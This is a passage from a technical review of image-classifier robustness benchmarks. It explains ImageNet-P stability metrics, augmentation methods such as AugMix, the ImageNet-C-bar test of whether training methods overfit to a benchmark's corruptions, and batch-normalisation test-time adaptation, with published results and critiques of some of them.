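where $\varepsilon$ is a small change drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$. Corruption robustness compares the classifier's answer with the correct label $y$. Here the comparison is with the classifier's own answer to the unaltered image, so the correct label plays no part.

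### How the sequences work

ImageNet-P turns each ImageNet validation photograph into ten sequences of more than 30 frames, one sequence for each perturbation: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, scaling and tilt (a slight turn in three dimensions, as if the camera had moved). Hendrycks and Dietterich used only ten perturbations because long sequences make the test slow.

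For eight of the ten perturbation types, each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. In a translation sequence, for example, the photograph slides from right to left one pixel at a time. The test compares each frame with the previous one to measure the effect of a small change, since the first and last frames would be about 30 pixels apart.

In the two noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph, and every later frame is the same photograph with fresh, faint noise. Neighbouring noisy frames have unrelated noise patterns, so comparing them would mix the effects of both. The test therefore compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame rather than with the frame before it.

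ImageNet-P also comes in smaller editions, such as Tiny ImageNet-P. Its training rules are the same as ImageNet-C's and allow cropping, even though cropping overlaps with the translation perturbation. Researchers can make the test harder by comparing frames two steps apart or by using sequences with stronger noise.

### Flip probability and flip rate

The basic measure is the flip probability, the share of comparisons in which the classifier's first choice changes. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, and let $a_{i,j}$ be the classifier's answer to frame $j$ of sequence $i$. Then

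$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{\text{number of frames after the first with } a_{i,j} \neq a_{i,j-1}}{m\,(n-1)}$$

The denominator is the total number of comparisons, since each sequence provides $n-1$ of them. For noise, $a_{i,1}$ takes the place of $a_{i,j-1}$.

ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scaling sequences. In a sequence of 31 frames, its answer changes between four and five times on average, although the object only grows or shrinks a little at each step. AlexNet's flip probability on the same sequences is 23.53%. ResNet-18's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, which is 66%. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

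Dividing by AlexNet's flip probabilities weights the perturbations unevenly, as dividing by its error rates does in mCE. AlexNet's prediction changes in 4.89% of comparisons on brightness and 30.06% on shot noise, so one percentage point on brightness counts about six times as much as one on shot noise. The published figures imply an unweighted average flip probability of about 14% for AlexNet and 8% for ResNet-50.

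Hendrycks and Dietterich left the classifier's probabilities out of the score because networks differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. They also offered no counterpart to relative mCE, since they found no natural way to define one.

### The top-5 distance

Some applications show users several guesses, and these can reshuffle while the first stays put. The top-5 distance measures this. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the place on one list of the class that ranks $i$ on the other. The formula in the paper is equivalent to

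$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left|\, i - \min(\sigma(i), 6) \,\right|$$

The distance is the total number of places that the original top five classes move, counting every place below fifth as sixth. If "golden retriever" and "Labrador" swap first and second place, each moves one place, so the distance is 2. If the fifth and sixth classes swap, the distance is 1, because only one of them was in the original top five. Completely reversing the top five gives a distance of 12.

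A model's score on each perturbation is its average top-5 distance over all comparisons, divided by AlexNet's average. On the scaling perturbation, ResNet-18 averages 3.6 and AlexNet 4.48, so ResNet-18 scores 80%. The mean of a model's scores on the ten perturbations is its mean top-5 distance (mT5D).

### Why stability needs accuracy beside it

A program that labels every photograph "goldfish" scores a perfect zero on both measures, despite a top-1 error of 99.9%. Flips also count against a classifier when they correct a mistake. *VLM-RobustBench* separates harmful flips (right to wrong) from helpful ones for its vision-language models on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones by 1.79% to 1.05% at low severity, and by a wider margin, 6.33% to 1.78%, at high severity.

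A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on another multiple-choice test after shifting, scaling and rotating the images. Shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials. Of 27,944 shifted images, 694 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points. A user who asked the same question about two nearly identical pictures would still notice when the answer changed.

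### What the first tests found

The table sets the two stability scores beside mCE, the error score for ImageNet-C. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 104.4 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
| VGG-11 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
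| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.4 | 56.4 | 76.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 74.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 62.2 | 43.2 | 65.9 |

ResNeXt-101 ranks first on all three scores, but the order of the other networks depends on the score. VGG-19's predictions change less often than ResNet-18's, although it makes more errors on corrupted images. On translation, its flip rate is 41, slightly better than ResNet-50's 44.

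Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved VGG-19's mCE and slightly improved its mean flip rate, from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its mT5D, from 78.6 to 80.5. The network's answer changed less often under noise, motion blur, snow and brightness changes, and more often under translation, rotation, scaling and zoom blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations is therefore too broad.

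Two of the methods tried on ImageNet-C also gave different results on ImageNet-P. Multiscale networks had lowered mCE but did not noticeably improve stability. Stability training, which is designed to keep predictions stable, had raised mCE, but its best version lowered ResNet-50's mean flip rate, though only from 58% to 57%.

Larger DenseNets and ResNeXts changed their answers less often than smaller ones, but larger models of other kinds do not always do so. Wani and colleagues compared the 2-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The larger version was more accurate (65.4% against 61.7%), but at least one alteration changed its answer on 47.6% of images, against 37.6% for the smaller version. Their alterations included misleading text written onto the picture, a much harsher test than anything in ImageNet-P.

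### A broken defence that improved stability

The largest improvement in the 2019 paper came from Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial examples. It trains a network to produce similar raw scores for an image and for a copy altered by an attacker. Other researchers had already broken the defence when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it. On Tiny ImageNet-P, a publicly available Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it had a 41% lower flip probability and a 40% lower top-5 distance, both in relative terms.

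Hendrycks and Dietterich reported gains on noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations, which is rare for any method. A defence can evidently fail against deliberate attacks and still help with the small accidental changes that cameras produce. But the result comes from one model on 64-pixel images, and the paper does not give that model's accuracy alongside the result, so readers can't tell whether the model became less accurate as it became more stable.

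Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found no such general benefit. They trained ResNet-18 networks on four kinds of adversarial example and measured how much accuracy the networks kept under ten common perturbations. The ordinary network kept 85% of its accuracy on average, and the adversarially trained ones kept 84% or 85%. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

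The averages combine large changes in both directions. Adversarial training raised the share of accuracy kept under Gaussian noise from 81% to between 91% and 96%, but lowered it under reduced contrast from 87% to between 73% and 78%, so "independent" describes the results poorly. The study makes a broad benefit from adversarial training look less likely, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because it used stronger perturbations and a different training method, and measured lost accuracy instead of flips.

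### How widely researchers have used ImageNet-P

Researchers soon began using ImageNet-P. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) studies networks that blur their internal signals before shrinking them, so that a one-pixel shift affects the output less. The blurring improved both mean flip rate and mCE, and made the networks steadier under perturbations other than shifts. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) also reports scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

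Later papers have continued to use ImageNet-P, usually alongside ImageNet-C. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports plain flip probabilities for the geometric perturbations. *NoisyMix* (2022) reports the mean flip rate next to accuracy on ImageNet-C, and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) includes ImageNet-P among six test sets.

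ImageNet-C has nevertheless become far more common than ImageNet-P. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) covers 53 studies. Of those on image classification, 28 used accuracy and seven used mCE. The review defines flip probability but does not list it among the measures in use. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues write in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) that existing tests mostly focus on ImageNet-C. Their overview of datasets lists ImageNet-C's corruptions under ImageNet-P, which suggests that ImageNet-P is little known.

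Wang and colleagues also ran dozens of newer networks on ImageNet-P. The best, a large transformer called BEiTv2-L, had a mean flip rate of 14.5. Their ResNet-50 scored 48.1, compared with 58.0 for the one tested in 2019, but theirs was a more accurate version, with an error of 19.9% on clean images instead of 23.9%.

The two stability scores agree less in these newer networks. The same ResNet-50 had an mT5D of 95.4, much worse than the 2019 figure of 78.3. Another transformer, MaxViT-L, had a mean flip rate of 24.6 but an mT5D of 85.1. A likely reason is that a network that gives nearly all the probability to its first choice leaves the others close to zero, where tiny changes can reorder them. If so, a poor mT5D may matter little to anyone who uses only the first answer.

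### Measuring movement inside the model

A flip also says little about how much a small change affected the network. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a simple condition for one. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in the network's raw scores for the clean image, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the scores. If the label flips, then

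$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

If the top class leads by 0.4, a perturbation that lowers its score by 0.2 and raises the runner-up's by 0.3 will flip the label. The same perturbation would not flip the label if the lead were 2. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the scores hardly moved or that the leads were large.

An alternative is to measure the embedding, the vector of numbers a model uses to represent an image. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* for six foundation models, large pretrained models whose embeddings other systems use as input. Four were versions of OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned images, and two were versions of Meta's DINOv2, trained on images alone.

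They applied nine of the ImageNet-C corruption types to each image at five evenly spaced strengths, mostly at mild settings, instead of using the ImageNet-P sequences. For example, their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, while ImageNet-C's runs from 0.08 to 0.38.

All the embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Liu and colleagues define three measures of how far the versions of one image spread out, each running from 0 (no movement) to 1:

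- The cosine measure takes the two embeddings that are furthest apart and computes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.
- The Euclidean measure is half the largest straight-line distance. It always equals the square root of the cosine measure, so it adds no information.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

The measures differ when embeddings spread in several directions. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle score 0.75 on the cosine measure but 1 on DivergenceRadius. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because they want an even spread to count as the worst case.

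Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINO v2 model of the same design and size. Two embeddings about 10 degrees apart would have a radius of 0.084. Under defocus blur, DINO v2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Embeddings from vision transformers moved less than those from ResNets of similar size. Embeddings generally moved more in larger CLIP models than in smaller ones, but less in the larger DINO v2 model than in the smaller one.

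Corruptions that moved the embeddings further also tended to reduce accuracy more. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 68.4% on clean ImageNet photographs to 59.0% under glass blur, the most harmful corruption, and to 67.3% under reduced contrast, the least harmful. Across the nine corruptions, the correlation between average radius and lost accuracy was 0.92 for this classifier and 0.89 for one built on the largest DINO v2 model. Nine corruptions are a small sample, but the radius can be computed without labels, so it could be useful for unlabelled images.

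Liu and colleagues' claim that the models are generally non-robust seems too strong, since the classifier built on DINO v2 started at 86.6% and lost between 0.2 and 4.4 points.

They also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to bring the embeddings of JPEG-compressed images closer to those of the originals. A second training goal, with weight $\lambda$, kept the embeddings of clean images near their old values. With $\lambda = 1$, the average radius was 0.06 and accuracy stayed at 68.0%. This result shows improvement only on the corruption used in training. Without the second goal ($\lambda = 0$), the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%, barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

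## Training-time augmentation and the ImageNet-C̄ test of overfitting to the benchmark

The most common way to make a classifier more robust is data augmentation, or training it on altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the 15 test corruptions. But different algorithms can produce similar-looking images, so a researcher can leave out all 15 and still train on something close to one of them.

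### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, set out to make training images more varied without ruining them. A long chain of edits can leave a photograph unrecognisable, so AugMix blends several lightly edited copies with the original:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels). Apply them one after another, at random strengths.
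2. Repeat this from the original image until there are three edited copies.
3. Average the copies pixel by pixel, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend the average with the original, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

If $x$ is the original and $c_i(x)$ is the $i$-th edited copy, the result is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

For example, with $m = 0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the three copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%.

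AugMix makes two such blends of every training image. It then adds a "consistency loss" to the usual training goal, which penalises the network for answering differently on the three versions. Let $p_0$ be the network's class probabilities for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two blends, and $M$ the average of all three. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

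The first term is the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer, applied only to the original image, whose correct label is $y$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for all three images, and it cannot exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

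Both the blending and the consistency loss reduce error. A Wide ResNet with ordinary training had an error of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark. Training on single chains of random edits reduced this to 17.0%, blending the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for effective combinations of edits. They removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) because these might overlap with ImageNet-C, and they used no noise or blur. They applied the same standard to a rival method, Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random patch of each image. Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so they tested the method with uniform noise instead.

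On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 12.2-point drop in mCE would be only 8.3 points if measured from the ResNet-50 in the 2019 benchmark paper. The comparison within one research group is more reliable, and a second group found nearly the same difference, with an mCE of 77 for an ordinary network and 65 for the released AugMix network.

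Error fell on all 15 corruptions. The largest improvement was on contrast, where the Corruption Error fell from 79 to 58 even though the contrast operation had been removed. The second largest was on motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66 even though training included no blur.

### Training on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, openly trained on Gaussian noise, one of the benchmark's test corruptions. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with the noise added to half of the images in each batch. They also tuned the noise's standard deviation and found that about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the benchmark's severity 5 (0.38).

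The table gives their accuracy figures for ImageNet-C and the mCE. "Speckle noise" is one of the benchmark's four validation corruptions. "Learned noise" comes from a small second network, which they trained to produce the noise that most degrades the classifier's performance.

| Training | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 42% | 39% | 77 |
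| Speckle noise | 54% | 45% | 46% | 68 |
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 47% | 49% | 64 |
| Learned noise, neighbouring pixels related | 64% | 47% | 50% | 63 |
| AugMix | 40% | 50% | 48% | 65 |

Gaussian noise gave a slightly better mCE than AugMix and barely lowered accuracy on clean images, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Its advantage over AugMix comes entirely from the noise corruptions. AugMix does better on the other twelve, but noise training still raised accuracy on those by about five points, which earlier work gave little reason to expect. Ford and colleagues had seen only a small benefit from Gaussian noise, but they trained from scratch, added noise to every image and drew its strength at random. The tuning evidently matters, since training on the benchmark's own five noise strengths helped less with the other corruptions than the single stronger setting did.

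Rusak and colleagues put a network's score in brackets if it had trained on a test corruption, and they reported a second score that excluded the noise corruptions.

### The gap in the 2019 rules

Speckle noise is harder to judge. It is not one of the 15 test corruptions, so its score needs no brackets. But training on it doubled accuracy on the three noise corruptions in the test and added only about two points on the other 12, so those three accounted for roughly three quarters of the total improvement.

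The 2019 rules explicitly allow uniform noise, which has a similar effect. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on patches of uniform noise, its Corruption Error on Gaussian noise fell from 79 to 67, almost as low as AugMix's 65. The rules exclude particular algorithms, but a network can evidently gain much of its robustness to one kind of noise by training on another.

Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as overlap. Rusak and colleagues put brackets around the score for learned noise when the generator treated every pixel separately. They left the brackets off when the generator could relate neighbouring pixels, arguing that this noise was different enough to avoid overfitting to the noise corruptions. But networks trained on the two versions did about equally well on those corruptions, with accuracies of about 65% and 64%, and both did better than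 the network trained on Gaussian noise, so it would have been more consistent to bracket both scores.

AugMix isn't free of the problem either. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, one of its augmentations, makes images look similar to those damaged by JPEG compression, which is one of the test corruptions.

### Measuring how similar two distortions are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, replaced such judgements by eye with a measurement. In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained each network with one type of simple operation, overlaying several altered copies of each image as AugMix does, and tested it on motion blur. Colour operations did not help. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a lot, probably because overlaid shifted copies of a photograph look blurred.

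To compare distortions in general, they used a network with ordinary training. Its last hidden layer turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. They located a distortion $t$ by the average change it causes in these numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

Two distortions are similar if their values of $f$ are close together. An augmentation method produces many different distortions, so Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 of them and took the one closest to the corruption in question. If $A$ is the sample and $\bar f_c$ is the average position of corruption $c$, the "minimal sample distance" is

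$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A}\,\left\|f(a) - \bar f_c\right\|$$

They chose the minimum because a few similar examples seem to be enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. An average over the whole mixture would not have reflected this.

They then trained a network on each of the 512 combinations of AugMix's nine operations. A network's error on a corruption tended to be lower when its combination was closer to that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness, so the measure can't confirm or rule out every suspected overlap.

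A combination with more operations is also more varied, and variety might itself lower the error. To better separate variety from similarity, they also drew 100,000 AugMix distortions and trained networks on small fixed subsets of them. About 100 of the distortions closest to the test corruptions were enough to beat regular AugMix, eventually by around one percentage point, whereas training on the most distant ones raised the error by about five. All the distortions came from the same nine operations, so similarity to the test corruptions evidently matters apart from variety.

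### Ten corruptions unlike the originals

If similarity explains the improvements, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the training images nor ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built such a test and called it ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping the images recognisable to people, and selected ten in four steps:

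1. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten of the corruptions at five severities. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
2. For every corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and averaged these distances.
3. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added to the average distance, and kept the top ten.
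4. Among the sets made up of these ten, they chose the one whose error was closest to that of ImageNet-C.

Without the first step, the procedure would tend to pick the corruptions that damaged the images most. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not choose corruptions on which a particular method would do badly.

The ten corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ are blue noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, plasma noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric sine waves, waves of a single frequency, sparkles, inverse sparkles and a refraction effect. CIFAR-10-C̄, for small images, uses a partly different set of ten. Many of these patterns are rare in real photographs, so the test is more useful for checking whether robustness is general than for predicting accuracy in practice.

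### Which improvements carried over

Mintun and colleagues tested seven training methods with a ResNet-50, using plain error rates. The last three columns of the table below show each method's improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points. The final column leaves out blue noise, for reasons explained below.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on C | Gain on C̄ | Gain on C̄ without blue noise |
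|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

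Every method gained less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept about 60%. DeepAugment, which alters images through a neural network's internal representation of them, kept a share similar to AugMix's.

Mintun and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-C̄ is harder than ImageNet-C by testing five robust models that do not depend mainly on augmentation, including an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The models' errors on ImageNet-C̄ ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, so the new set is not harder in general.

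Mintun and colleagues reported the rise in error from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C̄, which makes some methods look worse than they are. The rise is 7.3 points for both Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix. But on ImageNet-C̄, the combination's error is still 9.4 points lower than that of ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian's is only 1.1 points lower. This remaining gain is more useful than the rise in error for choosing a training method.

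Mintun and colleagues argue that some robustness does carry over, especially from methods that use a wide range of distortions. Their averages support this, but much of the gain comes from blue noise alone. AugMix reduced the error on blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, nearly half of its total improvement on ImageNet-C̄. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and that its large measured distance from the ImageNet-C corruptions may be a failure of their method.

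Without blue noise, the gains of AutoAugment, Stylized ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and learned noise almost disappear. AugMix keeps a third of its ImageNet-C gain, and the two DeepAugment variants keep nearly 40%. The remaining gains vary by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on single-frequency waves by 31 points and on inverse sparkles by just over two.

AugMix's results are more encouraging on small images. It cut a Wide ResNet's error by 15.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 11.1 on CIFAR-10-C̄. Patch Gaussian cut the error by 10.0 points on the first benchmark but only 3.3 on the second, where it raised the error on one new corruption, colour fringing, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

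Similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions does not fully explain the results. The gain from training on Stylized ImageNet was two thirds smaller on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, though its repainted photographs look like none of the corruptions in either set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the stylized images mostly help against distortions of fine detail, which are less common in ImageNet-C̄.

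They recommend treating each type of corruption as a data point. ImageNet-C contains millions of images but only 15 types of corruption, which is a tiny sample for judging robustness to new types. They therefore advise researchers to tune their methods on one group of corruptions and test them on a dissimilar group. In their view, the four validation corruptions from 2019 are too similar to the test corruptions to be used for tuning, and the speckle noise results support this.

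### Recent methods scored on both sets

Two papers from one research group in Beijing follow this advice in part, by reporting mCE on both sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies the filters in a network's first layers, which detect simple patterns. Early in training, between passes through the data, the method measures how similarly the filters respond to clean images and distorted copies of them. It stores the best set of filters so far, giving later sets a bonus because they distinguish classes better. It then keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of that half, made by shuffling the channels and then flipping or transposing the weights. Training then continues as usual.

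The method uses the distorted copies to choose filters, but not to compute the training loss. The 2019 rules cover training images and don't address whether a researcher may use test corruptions in this way. Yang and colleagues report that the method helps whichever distortions they use to choose the filters.

In the second paper, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that the first layers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images early in training, and less consistently later. They tried two remedies that don't add distorted images. One freezes the first layers after a few passes through the data. The other resets them to an earlier state partway through training, then lets them change only slowly.

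The table shows mCE before and after adding each method.

| Method | Added to | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress and Diversify | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| Suppress and Diversify | ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |
| Suppress and Diversify | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Freezing | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 71.7 → 70.8 | 74.0 → 73.6 |
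| Resetting | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 71.7 → 68.9 | 74.0 → 75.1 |
| Freezing | ResNet-50 with AutoAugment | 73.2 → 70.6 | 76.9 → 78.6 |

*Suppress and Diversify* lowered mCE by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 points on ImageNet-C̄ across the eleven ImageNet models in its main comparison, although the ImageNet-C̄ score became slightly worse for four of them. Freezing and resetting improved the ImageNet-C score in all ten combinations with other training methods, but worsened the ImageNet-C̄ score in six. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both methods improved both scores for all five network designs.

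Most of the losses on ImageNet-C̄ are too small to treat as real, because the two papers' AugMix baselines differ by about one point on each set and neither paper gives a margin of error for these scores. It is safer to conclude that several of the improvements on ImageNet-C did not carry over to the new corruptions at all.

Both papers lead with an average over four test sets, which hides this. One of the four is ImageNet-C, and another applies the same 15 corruptions to a newer collection of photographs, so half of the average depends on those corruptions. Adding Suppress and Diversify to AugMix improves the average by 2.5 points but worsens the ImageNet-C̄ score.

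Resetting the first layers adds no training images that could resemble the test, so its uneven results need a different explanation from Patch Gaussian's. Yang and colleagues found that freezing and resetting mainly reduce errors caused by medium and fine detail. That would help more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-C̄, for the reason Mintun and colleagues suggested for Stylized ImageNet.

In the same tables, AugMix improved mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on ImageNet-C̄ compared with the ordinary ResNet-50 in *Suppress and Diversify*, so this time the whole gain carried over. The gain on ImageNet-C was much smaller than the 12 points in the original AugMix paper.

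## Test-time adaptation: letting the model adjust to the corrupted images

The training methods in the previous section all change the network before the test. During the test, the network stays fixed and classifies each image independently of the others. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argued that this kind of test understates robustness in many applications. A car in a sandstorm or an inspection camera with dirt on its lens records many images with the same corruption, and a system could use these images to adjust even though they have no labels.

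Test-time adaptation means adjusting the network to the corrupted images while it is in use. The benchmark then measures how well the network performs after it has had a chance to adjust to a corruption, rather than how well it performs on first exposure, as in the 2019 protocol.

### Replacing the stored statistics

Many image networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalisation layers. Each channel carries the network's responses to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layer subtracts the channel's mean from each response and divides the result by the channel's standard deviation, giving the responses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. During testing, it uses a stored mean and variance that describe the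 whole training set.

The stored values no longer fit when the images are corrupted. Fog lowers contrast, for example, so edges produce weaker responses than they did in training. The normalised responses are then off-centre, and the later layers receive numbers outside their usual range.

Schneider and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the mean and variance from the corrupted test images. A handful of images gives an unreliable estimate, so they blend it with the stored values. If $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the stored mean and variance, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from $n$ test images, the layer gives the test images a weight $w$ and uses

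$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{n}{N+n}$$

The layer weights the stored values as if they came from $N$ images. It does not use them when $N = 0$, and when $N$ is very large the network behaves as it did before adaptation.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2.0 and a stored variance of 4.0, but a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.0 on eight foggy images. With $N = 16$, the weight $w$ is 8/24, or one third, so the blended mean is 1.5 and the blended variance is 3.0. A response of 0.5 is average for fog, so it should normalize to 0. The stored values give $(0.5 - 2.0)/2.0 = -0.75$, and the blended values give $(0.5 - 1.5)/\sqrt{3} \approx -0.58$. The foggy values alone would give exactly 0, but with only eight images they might be far from the true values for fog.

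### What this gained on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on batches of images that all had the same corruption and severity, and the network could use the whole batch before classifying the images. The table shows the mCE for networks trained in different ways.

| ResNet-50 trained with | No adaptation | Eight images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
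| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Learned noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Full adaptation used all 50,000 images for the ordinary network and 4,096 for the others. It reduced the ordinary network's error below that of the unadapted AugMix network without any retraining. It also helped the networks that were already robust, so the benefits of training and adaptation partly add up. Most of the improvement came within the first 32 to 64 images.

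With $N = 16$, adapting to even a single image at a time lowered the ordinary network's mCE to 71.4. This result stays closest to the 2019 protocol, because the network uses only the image it has to classify. Without the stored values ($N = 0$), the network needed about eight images to match its unadapted performance.

In Schneider and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network misclassified 23.9% of clean images and 60.8% of corrupted ones. Full adaptation lowered the error rate on corrupted images to 49.3%, removing 11.5 of the 36.9 points that corruption had added, or less than a third. These results don't support their conclusion that shifted means and variances explain most of the damage that corruption does.

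The method also depends on the corruption staying the same. On images with shuffled corruptions and severities, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately, had an error of 57.3% on the same images. On the ordinary test the adapted network did better, with an mCE of 62.2 against 72.4 for group normalisation. So batch normalisation with adaptation is the better choice for the inspection camera, but not for a service that receives photographs from the public.

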